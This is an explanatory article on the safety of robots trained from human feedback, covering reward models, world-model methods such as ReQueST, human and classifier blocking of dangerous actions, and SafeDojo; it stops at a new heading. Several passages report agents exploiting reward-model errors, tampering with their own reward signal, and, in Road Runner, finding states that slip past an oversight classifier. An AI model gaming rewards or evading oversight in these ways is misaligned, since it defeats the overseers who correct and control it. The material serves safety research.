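# Safety of robot learning from human feedback: what evaluators can and cannot foresee

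## How does a robot learn from human evaluations, and what harm can it do?

In robot learning from human feedback, people judge what a robot does, and a learning algorithm uses their judgements to change the robot's behaviour. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score called the reward. In a video game the points can serve as the reward, but household tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be calculated from its sensor readings, and a simple formula for this often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

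A robot with a wheeled base, one arm and a gripper clears the table after dinner and puts the glasses in a cupboard. Several times a second, it receives camera images and joint positions and sends commands to its motors. Its policy is the learned rule that picks the next action from what it senses. To improve the policy, an engineer records short clips of real or simulated behaviour (research papers usually call them "segments"). A person, the evaluator, watches two clips, such as one in which the arm sets a glass down upright and one in which it drags the glass along the shelf, and says which is better. That statement is a preference. Nobody can watch every second of training, so a separate function, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that reproduces the evaluators' preferences, and its scores are used when no evaluator is watching.

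### The training loop

Much later work builds on the loop that Christiano and colleagues described. They ran it on Atari games and on simulated robots, never on a physical machine. It goes like this:

1. The current policy acts, and the system records the results. At the very start the policy is random.
2. The system picks pairs of clips and shows them to an evaluator, who can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them.
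3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores agree as well as possible with all the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it collects more reward, as the reward model counts it.
5. The changed policy behaves differently, which yields new clips, and the loop starts again.

The method requires little human effort. Clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, though Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with real human answers. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Across the experiments, evaluators judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The reward model extrapolated the scores for the rest,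 and whether such scores are accurate for dangerous behaviour is a large part of the open question about the safety of these methods.

Christiano and colleagues showed why step 5 matters. When they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning and then let the policy train alone, the policy moved into behaviour that the early clips did not contain, and the reward model scored it inaccurately. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on endlessly. The same problem occurs on physical robots. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) trained a Sawyer arm to lift and stack objects, and found that early policies often exploited what they called "delusions", high scores for undesired behaviour. To correct this, a person annotated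 episodes that showed the delusion, and the team then refit the reward model and trained again. They typically went through this cycle two or three times per task.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, ran the loop from scratch on one arm of a physical Mobile ALOHA robot. Each step moved the gripper at most 2 cm and took about a second. The evaluator made 20 comparisons every 500 steps. Learning to open a drawer took 720 comparisons and 18,200 steps, or about five hours of arm motion, and someone had to put the drawer back by hand after every 50 steps. The evaluator was a vision-language model (a neural network that processes images and text together), so the experiment shows that the loop can run on real hardware, but not how well people would have judged the clips.

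### From preferences to a reward

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Write $R(A)$ for the reward model's scores added up over all the moments of clip A, and $R(B)$ for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that an evaluator prefers B is

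$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(B) - R(A))}}.$$

If 80% of evaluators prefer clip B, the one with the upright glass, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Solving for the difference gives $R(B) - R(A) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A difference of zero means an even split.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

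$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\, \mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right].$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ record the evaluator's answer: 0 and 1 if the evaluator preferred B, and one half each for a tie. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that the evaluator could not compare. In the 80% example, a reward model that scores both clips equally has an average loss of 0.69 per answer. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the model scores B 1.39 higher than A. When the difference is 3, the loss rises to 0.65, because the model overestimates the probability that evaluators prefer B and the 20% who chose A add heavily to the loss.

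People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. The predicted probability of either choice then can't exceed 95%, and the same 80% agreement implies a larger difference in reward, $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$.

The formula uses only the difference between two clips' totals, so adding the same constant to every total changes no predicted preference. If an evaluator sees the arm knock over a glass in one clip and strike a person in the other, and sensibly prefers the first, the data don't show that both were unacceptable. Each total also combines progress and danger in one number, so more progress can offset more danger. Some methods fit a separate cost model that scores only danger, so that an engineer can cap it.

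### Other forms of feedback

A safe/unsafe label avoids the first of these problems, since an evaluator can mark both clips as unsafe, but unlike a comparison, it requires evaluators to share a standard of what unsafe means. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Working with a simulated racing car, they asked real users for a preference and the reason behind it. In their example weighting, a preference with a safety reason enters the loss with weight 1, and a preference for any ordinary reason with weight 0.75. The loss for an ordinary preference is lowest when the two scores differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, while the loss for a safety preference keeps falling as the difference grows.

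Evaluators can also sketch a curve of how far a task has advanced at each moment of a video, from 0 to 1. The interface that Cabi and colleagues built for this lets a person annotate hundreds of frames a minute. Their annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others but poorly on the overall scale, so the reward model learned only the ordering within each episode and which frames counted as success. Cabi and colleagues noted that the method suits tasks where a person can reliably compare two moments, and would be hard to use where variable speed matters. This is a problem for safety because speed often determines whether physical contact is harmful.

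Finally, a person can intervene by stopping, blocking or correcting the robot while it acts. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a study on a real Franka arm, an operator stepped in to bring the gripper back when it drifted toward an unsafe position, and the algorithm treated each correction as a preference. But interventions do not always mark a danger. *Q-OIL* (2026), which analysed how real users correct manipulation robots, found that people intervene when the robot's progress stalls, and that their corrections are suboptimal. An algorithm that treats every intervention as a sign of danger will therefore label some behaviour unsafe when the user was only impatient.

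Interventions have become important because of how engineers now build general-purpose robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the glasses in the cupboard", into robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) that developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Human evaluation comes afterwards, to correct a policy that can already do a good deal. *BEE* (2026), a method for refining VLAs on real robots, treats human corrections as indispensable because free exploration on hardware costs too much. It also found that the corrections were consistent along some directions of movement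 and variable along others. Corrections are worse on humanoids, because operators also find it hard to control a whole body and two dexterous hands. *ROVE* (2026) warns that a robot can learn hesitant or plainly wrong movements if it copies such corrections as if an expert had made them.

### Harm to the robot, to people and to the surroundings

A robot can damage itself. In August 2026 Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, reported on a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw off a shower of sparks. ("Training" there need not mean that a learning algorithm was running.)

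A robot can hurt people. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that, after the incident that summer, engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". The Hungarian news report *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (Mandiner, 2026) places the event in Xinjiang and says a circular martial-arts kick caught a child standing beside the robot. The child doubled over but, according to local press, escaped serious injury. If the engineers were right, the robot moved correctly and the danger was that a child stood within its reach. In September, a humanoid in China kicked its own developer during a demonstration. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, citing Reuters, reports that the kick knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt, but the incident shows that an operator may lose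 a hand-held control just when it is needed to stop the robot. A rehearsed kick need not come from a learned policy, so these cases are evidence about the danger of robots moving near people, not about human feedback.

Harm to the surroundings is less newsworthy and probably much more common. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built a simulator add-on that keeps a health value for every object in a household scene and for the robot, starting at 100 and falling with damage. It covers mechanical damage from impact, squeezing or pulling, heat and cold damage, and damage from liquids, as when water reaches a laptop. For mechanical damage the rule is

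$$d = \Lambda \,\max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the load on the part, $\mathcal{E}$ the load it can bear and $\Lambda$ a measure of how fast it deteriorates beyond that. Brittle things get a low $\mathcal{E}$ and a high $\Lambda$. The load itself weighs sudden impact and sustained pressure separately, because a paper cup survives a drop better than a squeeze. Balaji and colleagues built this because most robot simulators count a task as done whenever the goal is reached. A robot that puts the glass away and cracks it in the process gets full marks.

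Any of these harms can happen while the robot is learning or after people have put it to use, and the two stages call for different precautions. During learning, the policy is still poor and deliberately varies its behaviour, but engineers can fence the robot in and stand by. The finished robot behaves more predictably, but it works in places where nobody is on guard. When Wu and colleagues trained a real robot arm, a main failure during learning was excessive force, such as a hard shove against an object's handle. Such force is more dangerous when a robot touches a person. *PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a robot that touches a person's body with its whole arm and learns where that person tolerates pressure. It has to learn by trying different orders of priority among the contacts, but relieving pressure in one place leaves the arm less freedom to relieve it in others, so a trial can increase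 the force elsewhere. The robot therefore retracts after a complaint, tries the alternatives in a simulated copy of the situation, and resumes contact only when it has settled on one.

Some robots will keep learning from their owners after delivery, so for them the two phases overlap. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of such machines, points out that owners also teach the robot how hard to push. One controller it describes takes a force limit as an input, which ranged from 5 to 15 newtons during training. A humanoid that learns the wrong preference may press too hard on someone's arm, whereas a chatbot would give a worse answer.

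### Trial and error with mass and force

A robot trained by reinforcement learning learns that an action is bad by taking it. Kazantzidis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which would have to bump into a post to learn not to. In a simulator, the bump only requires a reset, but a physical arm hits with energy that grows with the square of its speed. A 5 kg mass carries 2.5 joules at one metre per second and 10 joules at two. Li and colleagues contrast physical harm with harmful text, which a filter can still catch before anyone reads it. A filter can't undo a cut from a misapplied surgical tool. Practice on hardware also can't run faster than real time, and every additional attempt adds wear and another chance of an accident.

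The preference loop leaves this difficulty in place and in one respect adds to it. The reward model learns that a broken glass is bad from clips of broken glasses or something similar. If all the clips come from the physical robot, a glass has to break before an evaluator can judge the outcome. In both real-arm experiments above, engineers added the safeguards by hand. Cabi and colleagues confined the gripper to a space of 35 by 35 by 15 cm. Wu and colleagues also restricted the workspace, and added a penalty whenever something blocked a commanded movement.

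The clips can instead come from a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot would sense after a given sequence of actions. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' version, one network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current one, the chosen action and a memory of what came before. Both learn from recordings of past driving. A user then drives for a few minutes inside the simulator, where going onto the grass or hitting another car harms nobody, and the clips for comparison come from those drives. However, the simulator's physics is also learned, so it may be inaccurate.

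### What the evaluator has to do

People often use the term "human oversight" without distinguishing three tasks that a person can fail at separately. An evaluator has to think of the situations that matter, notice danger in the clip on the screen, and predict what will happen after the clip ends.

For the kitchen robot, the situations that matter might include a child reaching into the cupboard, a cracked glass, or a wet floor under the wheels. In the standard loop, the policy produces the behaviour, a selection rule picks the pairs, and the evaluator compares them without being asked to think of such situations. Christiano and colleagues used a rule that prioritises pairs for which several reward models' predictions differ, and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking at random. They also suspected that contractors working at uneven rates had concentrated the answers in narrow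 parts of the game. Coverage is the extent to which the rated behaviour includes what the policy may later do. Cabi and colleagues tried to widen it by having people also annotate recordings from other tasks. The user who drives around in a world model can widen it deliberately, provided they think of the right things to try.

Evaluators can notice only what the clip shows. Standard simulated robot tasks subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque. A grip that is about to break a glass may look the same as a safe one until the glass breaks. Evaluators can also miss visible errors. For *WorldPhy* (2026), four annotators with robotics experience rated about 2,000 robot videos generated by world models. The physical violations in such videos can be brief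 and fill only a small part of the frame.

Suppose a two-second clip ends with the arm having left the glass upright, with a third of its base over the edge of the shelf. Nothing bad has happened yet, so the evaluator will mark the clip down only if they predict that the next slam of the cupboard door will bring the glass down. Making that prediction before the outcome is known is foresight, while judging the clip after seeing the glass fall, in reality or in simulation, is hindsight. Longer clips let evaluators see some outcomes they would otherwise have to predict, but take longer to evaluate. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. They chose the shortest length at which evaluators didn't spend most of their time working out what they were looking at.

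Reinforcement learning can make up for some missing foresight. If evaluators gave low ratings to clips of falling glasses, and glasses fall later in training, the algorithm can trace the low reward back to the careless placement without any evaluator having predicted the fall. This works for consequences that occur during training, soon enough and often enough for the algorithm to connect them with their cause. An operator at the controls has no such help. In *OHP-RL*, the operator had to guess where the gripper would end up and act while it was still drifting. The users in *Q-OIL* mostly reacted after the robot had stopped making progress, which requires no prediction.

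## Can a robot learn what is dangerous without doing harm while it learns?

Reinforcement learning can link a broken glass to the careless way it was placed, but only after the glass has broken. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this harm. One is to let the dangerous behaviour happen only inside a world model, where people can judge it. The other is to have a person watch the robot and block dangerous actions before it carries them out. Both approaches have reduced accidents in games and simulations, but some risk remains because somebody has to collect the data for the world model, and a classifier eventually has to replace the person who watches.

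### Rating behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). In the standard training loop, evaluators judge clips of whatever the current policy happens to do. ReQueST composes clips inside a world model instead, and searches for those whose ratings would teach the reward model most. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tested a version in which real people supplied all the data. It goes like this:

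1. People steer the agent around its surroundings. They explore as widely as they can but keep out of danger. A world model learns from the recordings to predict the next images from the actions.
2. The system makes clips in the world model from random actions. Evaluators rate them, and a fitting procedure trains a first reward model on the ratings.
3. The system searches for actions that lead, in the world model, to clips with the highest and the lowest predicted reward. Evaluators rate these clips as well.
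4. The fitting procedure updates the reward model. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a person considers the reward model good enough.
5. The agent goes to work in the real surroundings, where it acts by planning. It tries out many sequences of actions in the world model, carries out the first part of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again.

The clips with the highest predicted reward expose mistakes in the reward model. Suppose a kitchen robot's reward model scores an arm highest when it shoves glasses into the cupboard at full speed, because every fast clip so far ended well. The search will find such a clip, and an evaluator can mark it down before a physical arm tries the movement. The clips with the lowest predicted reward supply examples of danger, which ordinary behaviour seldom contains. Reddy and colleagues also searched for clips on which several reward models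 disagreed, and for clips that differed as much as possible from earlier ones. When they left out one type at a time in a car-racing game, omitting the low-reward clips worsened the results most, because unsafe driving was rare unless the search targeted it.

A search without limits would produce nonsense, such as a glass that jumps across the room. ReQueST therefore looks for the clip $\tau$ with the largest value of

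$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a rating of the clip would be, $p$ is the clip's probability according to the world model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of realism. Take a strange clip with $J = 5$ and $\log p = -10$, and an ordinary one with $J = 2$ and $\log p = -1$. With $\lambda = 0$ the strange clip wins by 5 to 2. With $\lambda = 1$ the ordinary clip wins by 1 to −5.

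In the racing game, fully realistic clips worked best, but in a simple navigation task, clips that did not have to be realistic worked better. The agent trained from one corner of a map and later had to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. It rarely came near the trap in training, but an unconstrained clip could show any point on the map. A reward model trained on unconstrained clips recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on clips of real behaviour failed 75% of the time.

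The conditions in these experiments were favourable. A program that knew the true answers acted as the evaluator, and the researchers wrote the navigation task's world model by hand. The racing game's world model learned from random driving, which on a physical road would cause the crashes that the method is meant to prevent. The experiments show that imagined clips can teach a reward model about danger, but not that the whole process can be harmless.

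### A test with real evaluators

Rahtz and colleagues used careful human play instead of the random actions, and human evaluators instead of the program. Their agent saw a computer-generated arena in the first person and had to eat three apples by going close to them. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

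Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each (160 person-hours) and recorded about 10 million frames. Rating the clips took only 10 person-hours. To rate a clip, a contractor drew a curve over it, similar to the progress curves in Cabi and colleagues' work, except that it could go below zero. When the agent came close to the edge, the contractor had to draw the lowest value immediately, even if an apple was nearby.

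Even in the best case, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events. But the ordinary agent eventually ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. Rahtz and colleagues attributed the ReQueST agent's failures largely to the world model's poor image quality, so a better world model might improve its performance somewhat without more falls.

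Every unsafe event in ReQueST's training was a contractor's mistake during exploration. The researchers had not tried hard to prevent these mistakes, and expected that incentives to be careful could bring the number close to zero. That is plausible in a game, but with a physical robot, each operator's mistake is a real accident, and a world model needs recordings from throughout the environment, including places where mistakes are more likely. Rahtz and colleagues also suggested recording people at tasks they already do, which adds no accidents. This would work better for cars, which people already drive, than for a new kind of robot arm that nobody operates yet.

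The method did not need the contractors' falls. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model on the rest and collected new ratings, the finished agent's safety didn't change significantly. An agent can therefore learn to avoid falls without examples of them in its world model's training data, if evaluators mark approaching the edge as bad.

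A second arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. The distance between two red blocks in the arena determined an ordinary agent's reward. The agent could push the blocks apart to keep its reward high until the end of the episode. The ordinary agent did this and ate almost no apples. The ReQueST agent, whose evaluators had marked going near the blocks as bad, was the only one that could do the task. It still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the first arena, because the smaller versions of the second arena left little room to get past them.

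Somebody also has to decide when the agent is safe enough to leave the world model. An engineer could in principle run it there for many episodes and count the falls, but the predicted images did not stay reliable for that long. Apples appeared and disappeared, and some scenes became a jumble of colours. The researchers instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in the actual arena, and acknowledged that this would not be possible in the real world. On a robot, such trial runs could do the harm that the earlier steps had avoided.

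The blur also affected the scores, because contractors had instructions to draw a zero whenever they couldn't tell what was happening. An agent looking at a bare wall got the same value, so an unreadable future counted as neutral, whatever it might have contained. Giving such futures a low score would be more cautious for a robot among people, but the robot would then avoid everything its world model predicts badly, which may include much of its work.

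Planning was slow, too. The agent compared 128 sequences of 100 steps each, carried out 50 steps and then planned again. With 50 processors working in parallel, an episode of 900 steps took about 15 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for a person. Unlike a game, a robot beside a moving person can't pause for the roughly 50 seconds each plan took. Faster computers reduce this problem, as do policies trained inside the world model.

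### When nothing separates safe from unsafe

The edge of the arena suits this method because danger increases gradually as the agent approaches it, and the low ratings cover a whole strip of floor that the agent must cross before it falls. Rahtz and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, and the cup is lost once the gripper opens. An evaluator sees a firm grip in one frame and a falling cup in the next, with nothing in between to rate poorly. A world model trained only on careful handling has no examples of a drop either, so it may not predict one.

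They proposed two remedies. An engineer could let the robot drop plastic cups and hope that what the world model learns also applies to porcelain. Or the robot could stay so close to well-rated behaviour, carrying the cup with the gripper shut, that it never needs to predict a drop. The second remedy has limits even in their own arena, where red blocks stood between the agent and the apples, because an agent that knows only the goal will walk into the blocks. Plastic cups look more promising because they give the world model real examples of what happens when a gripper opens, and an evaluator who watches one fall knows what the fall would do to porcelain. The world model still has to handle differences in weight and grip, though, and there is no cheap substitute for a person's hand.

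The method also needs people who can explore safely. Twenty contractors could learn to walk around an arena, but few people can fly a helicopter. Rahtz and colleagues pointed out that careful exploration would not produce the aerobatic manoeuvres that the world model has to learn.

### Predicted contact on a real arm

Researchers have since used world models with physical robots, but with a different danger signal. In *SafeDojo* (2026), a VLA practises inside a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each group of eight commands. Instead of people rating clips, a cost model estimates the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each step. The cost model learned from 3,000 episodes with collisions and 3,000 without, all from a conventional simulator that registers collisions automatically. The data from the real arm consisted of 50 collision-free demonstrations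 per task.

During practice, the VLA tries 16 sequences of actions from the same starting image. Each sequence gets a task score and a cost, which is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Averaging only the worst steps keeps a short collision from disappearing in a long movement. If 16 steps out of 200 have a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest have none, the plain average is 0.07, but the cost is 0.9. The algorithm then rewards each sequence according to

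$$\hat{A}^{\text{task}} - \eta\, \hat{A}^{\text{cost}},$$

where the two terms state how far the sequence's task score and cost lie above or below the average of the 16, in standard deviations. The weight $\eta$ adjusts itself. After each update, it changes by 0.05 times the difference between the average cost and a permitted budget of 0.2. With an average cost of 0.5, $\eta$ grows by 0.015 per update, so danger weighs more and more until the cost comes down.

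The engineer therefore doesn't have to guess a fixed weighting of collisions against progress. But training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which gave $\eta$ little time to adjust, and the results depended a good deal on its starting value. On one simulated task, 38% of attempts succeeded without a collision when $\eta$ started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2, and 26% when it started at 0.6.

The developers then ran the policy on real Franka arms in five tabletop tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster, with a box in the way. The robot completed the task in 76% of 50 trials, and in 70% it did so without touching the box. For the starting policy, which had only been trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations, the rates were 20% and 10%. This large improvement required no real collisions, but ten trials per task are too few to reveal a rare accident.

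The simulated results are more numerous and more sobering. Averaged over 16 tasks, the policy trained with SafeDojo still hit something in about 27% of episodes, against 36% for the policy it started from. Adding a safety filter to the starting policy reduced collisions further, to about 18% of episodes, but that version finished only 28.5% of the tasks without a collision, compared with 53% for SafeDojo. Success without a collision is a sensible measure for someone who wants the task done, but a person standing next to the robot will care more about how often it hits things. SafeDojo's lead over the best alternative also fell from 8.25 percentage points to about 0.1 when the obstacles were in layouts the policies had not trained on.

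Contact is a convenient signal because a simulator can detect it without human judgement. But the labels record only whether a collision occurred, so a light touch and a hard blow count the same, which the developers list as a limitation. A person could tell them apart, and would also know that leaning on a laptop is worse than leaning on a cushion. ReQueST can use such judgements. SafeDojo's trials show that learning about danger in a world model can carry over to a physical arm, but they do not show whether human ratings would carry over too.

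### Blocking dangerous actions

A robot doesn't need a world model if somebody stops every dangerous action in time, as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a training method and tested it on Atari games. A person reviews each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. After a few hours, a neural network learns from the recorded decisions to imitate the person's blocks, and it then permanently takes over the blocking.

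The classifier scores each action from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch practically all the catastrophes in their data, though this also blocked some safe actions. But if the threshold is too low, the agent can't move enough to learn anything.

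Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents for 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

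Saunders and colleagues also found that the penalty was not enough by itself. After an initial period of human blocking, agents that received large penalties but could act freely kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, the reason was "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network that keeps learning loses old lessons it no longer practises. Once the agent had mastered the game, it rarely went near the forbidden zone and so got little practice at avoiding it. The probability that it would choose a forbidden move then drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped entirely only when the researchers switched off both learning and randomness. This is a reason to keep the block in place permanently for a household robot that goes on learning from its owner.

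### Why the third game went wrong

The classifier worked well in Pong, where the forbidden zone always looks the same. It even stopped an agent that earlier training had rewarded for entering the zone. In Road Runner, the character can die in many places and in many ways, and the 20,000 frames that a human watched did not cover them all.

The agent could also gain points by losing a life at the right moment, because it could then repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The first version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That corner looked different from the rest of the game, and the classifier did not block the action. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

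The agent found this attack without anyone designing it, by varying its behaviour at random and keeping whatever raised its score. In effect, it was searching for inputs that the classifier misjudges. The search becomes more thorough the longer the agent trains and the more a dangerous action raises its score. A classifier that does well on recordings made while a human was watching can therefore fail later, when the agent behaves differently.

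Saunders and colleagues spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training frames, then trained the classifier again. The average death rate dropped from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. So a large part of the failure came from the overseers' labeling errors, even though they were researchers who had invented the rule and were watching a slowed-down game. The remaining rate of one death in 10,000 frames would still be far too high for a machine that acts several times a second near people.

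### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues gave a simple formula for the time a person has to spend:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person spends on each observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and 120 examples were enough. The person therefore spent $0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900$ seconds, or 4.4 hours.

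Examples of danger take longer to collect as the agent improves, because $\rho$ grows. Once the Pong agent had learned to keep out of the zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days without a break, to teach a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Real robots are closer to the careful agent. A VLA is first trained to imitate demonstrations, so it rarely attempts anything dangerous. Wu and colleagues' arm needed 18,200 steps to learn to open a drawer. To produce 120 examples of danger in that time, it would have had to attempt a dangerous action about once every 150 steps.

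One way to reduce the time a person must spend watching is to make the agent get into danger more often. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) did this in simulation. It withheld the penalty for collisions while the person watched, so that the agent didn't learn to avoid obstacles too soon, and sometimes started the agent right next to one. Each judgement took about 0.1 seconds, and the person watched for three to five hours per task. On a physical robot, this method would require the person to react correctly more often. ReQueST's low-reward clips also increase the share of dangerous examples, but they do so in the world model, where a late reaction does no harm. For rare dangers, ReQueST's approach seems to be a better use of an evaluator's time, as long as the world model can depict the danger.

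### Dangers that are too late to block

Human oversight of this kind assumes that blocking an action at the last moment can still prevent harm. Saunders and colleagues called dangers that can be prevented this way "locally avoidable" and used only these in their experiments. For example, a Pong paddle can turn back just before it enters a forbidden zone. But when the ball is about to pass the paddle, no move can prevent the loss of a point, and the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The overseers in the experiments had to recognise an imminent catastrophe but didn't need to be skilled at the game.

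A person may not be able to stop a moving robot in time to prevent harm, because anything with mass takes time and distance to stop. An arm that moves at one metre per second and brakes at five metres per second squared needs 0.2 seconds and 10 centimetres to stop. If the person takes 0.8 seconds to react, which is how long each observation took in Pong, the arm travels another 80 centimetres before it starts braking. Engineers can make the robot wait for approval before each movement, but they can't slow down events around it, such as a glass falling or a child running.

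Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of weak brakes with two versions of a simulated task in which a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version, the puck can stop from full speed in a single step. In the other, its brakes are less than a tenth as strong, so stopping takes 13 steps and about six times the distance it covers in one step at full speed. A blocking classifier like that of Saunders and colleagues protected the first puck but failed with the second. It also failed in tasks with a simulated two-jointed arm and a four-legged walker.

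Their own method adds a world model to the blocking. Before each action, the system predicts the next several steps under the current policy. If the classifier flags any of them as dangerous, a planner takes over and searches for actions that avoid the danger while there is still time. With this look-ahead, both pucks had almost no catastrophes during training, and the other simulated tasks had fewer than with blocking alone.

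Xu and colleagues divided the work in a way that is useful for human evaluation in general. Their overseers labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe, which people can do quickly, and the world model predicted where the puck was heading. However, the model looks ahead a fixed number of steps, and whoever sets that number has to know roughly how early a danger begins. A dozen steps are enough for a sliding puck, but the glass that stands a third over the edge of the shelf may fall hours later, when somebody slams the cupboard door. A look-ahead of a few seconds would miss that fall, so a person would have to foresee it and label the overhanging glass itself as unsafe.

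### Interventions on physical robots

Users of physical robots also intervene out of impatience, as in *Q-OIL*, so a classifier trained on their interventions would block slow behaviour as well as dangerous behaviour.

Higher task success after training on interventions is also weak evidence of safety, because a robot can finish a task and still hit something on the way. In the Franka trials in SafeDojo, one policy had practised in a world model with task success as its only goal. It completed 33 of 50 trials, more than any policy except SafeDojo's own, but touched the box in 22 of those 33.

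## Does training on preferences make the finished robot safer?

A policy trained only for task success will let the robot collide with things on the way, as the Franka trials showed. Training on preferences could correct this, because people comparing clips mark down the ones with collisions. How well this works depends on how large a penalty the reward model derives from their answers.

### One contact for one finished task

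Suppose evaluators compare clips of the kitchen robot. If one clip shows a finished task and the other an unfinished one, 99% prefer the finished task. If the arm touches a person in one clip and keeps clear in the other, 99% prefer the clip without contact. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both differences in reward have the same size:

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} = \ln 99 \approx 4.6.$$

Finishing a task therefore adds 4.6 to the reward, and touching a person subtracts 4.6. A careful policy that finishes 80 of 100 tasks without any contact scores 80 × 4.6 = 368. A hasty policy that finishes 95 tasks and touches people 14 times scores (95 − 14) × 4.6 ≈ 373. The algorithm will select the hasty policy, because the total rises whenever each added contact comes with more than one extra success.

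The evaluators answered sensibly, and the fit is correct. But the scale reflects how many people agree, which doesn't reliably indicate how bad an outcome is. Perhaps 99% would also prefer a neat stack of plates to a crooked one, in which case the reward would penalize a crooked stack as much as touching a person.

More answers to the same questions hardly help. For one contact to count as much as 100 unfinished tasks, the difference would have to be 460. Only about one answer in $e^{460}$ would then go the other way, which is too few for any survey to measure. If all evaluators agree, the best-fitting difference is infinite. In practice it grows until training stops, so its size depends on the training settings and is unrelated to injuries.

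It helps more to compare the two outcomes directly. Evaluators could compare an arm that finishes the task but touches a person with one that gives up and keeps its distance. If 99% prefer the arm that gives up, the penalty for contact must exceed the 4.6 reward for finishing by another 4.6, for a total of 9.2. The robot will then accept a contact in exchange for slightly more than two successes, which is still a bad trade. To teach it that a contact is worse than 100 failures, someone would have to compare a contact with 100 failures, which don't fit into a two-second clip.

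### Asking for the reason

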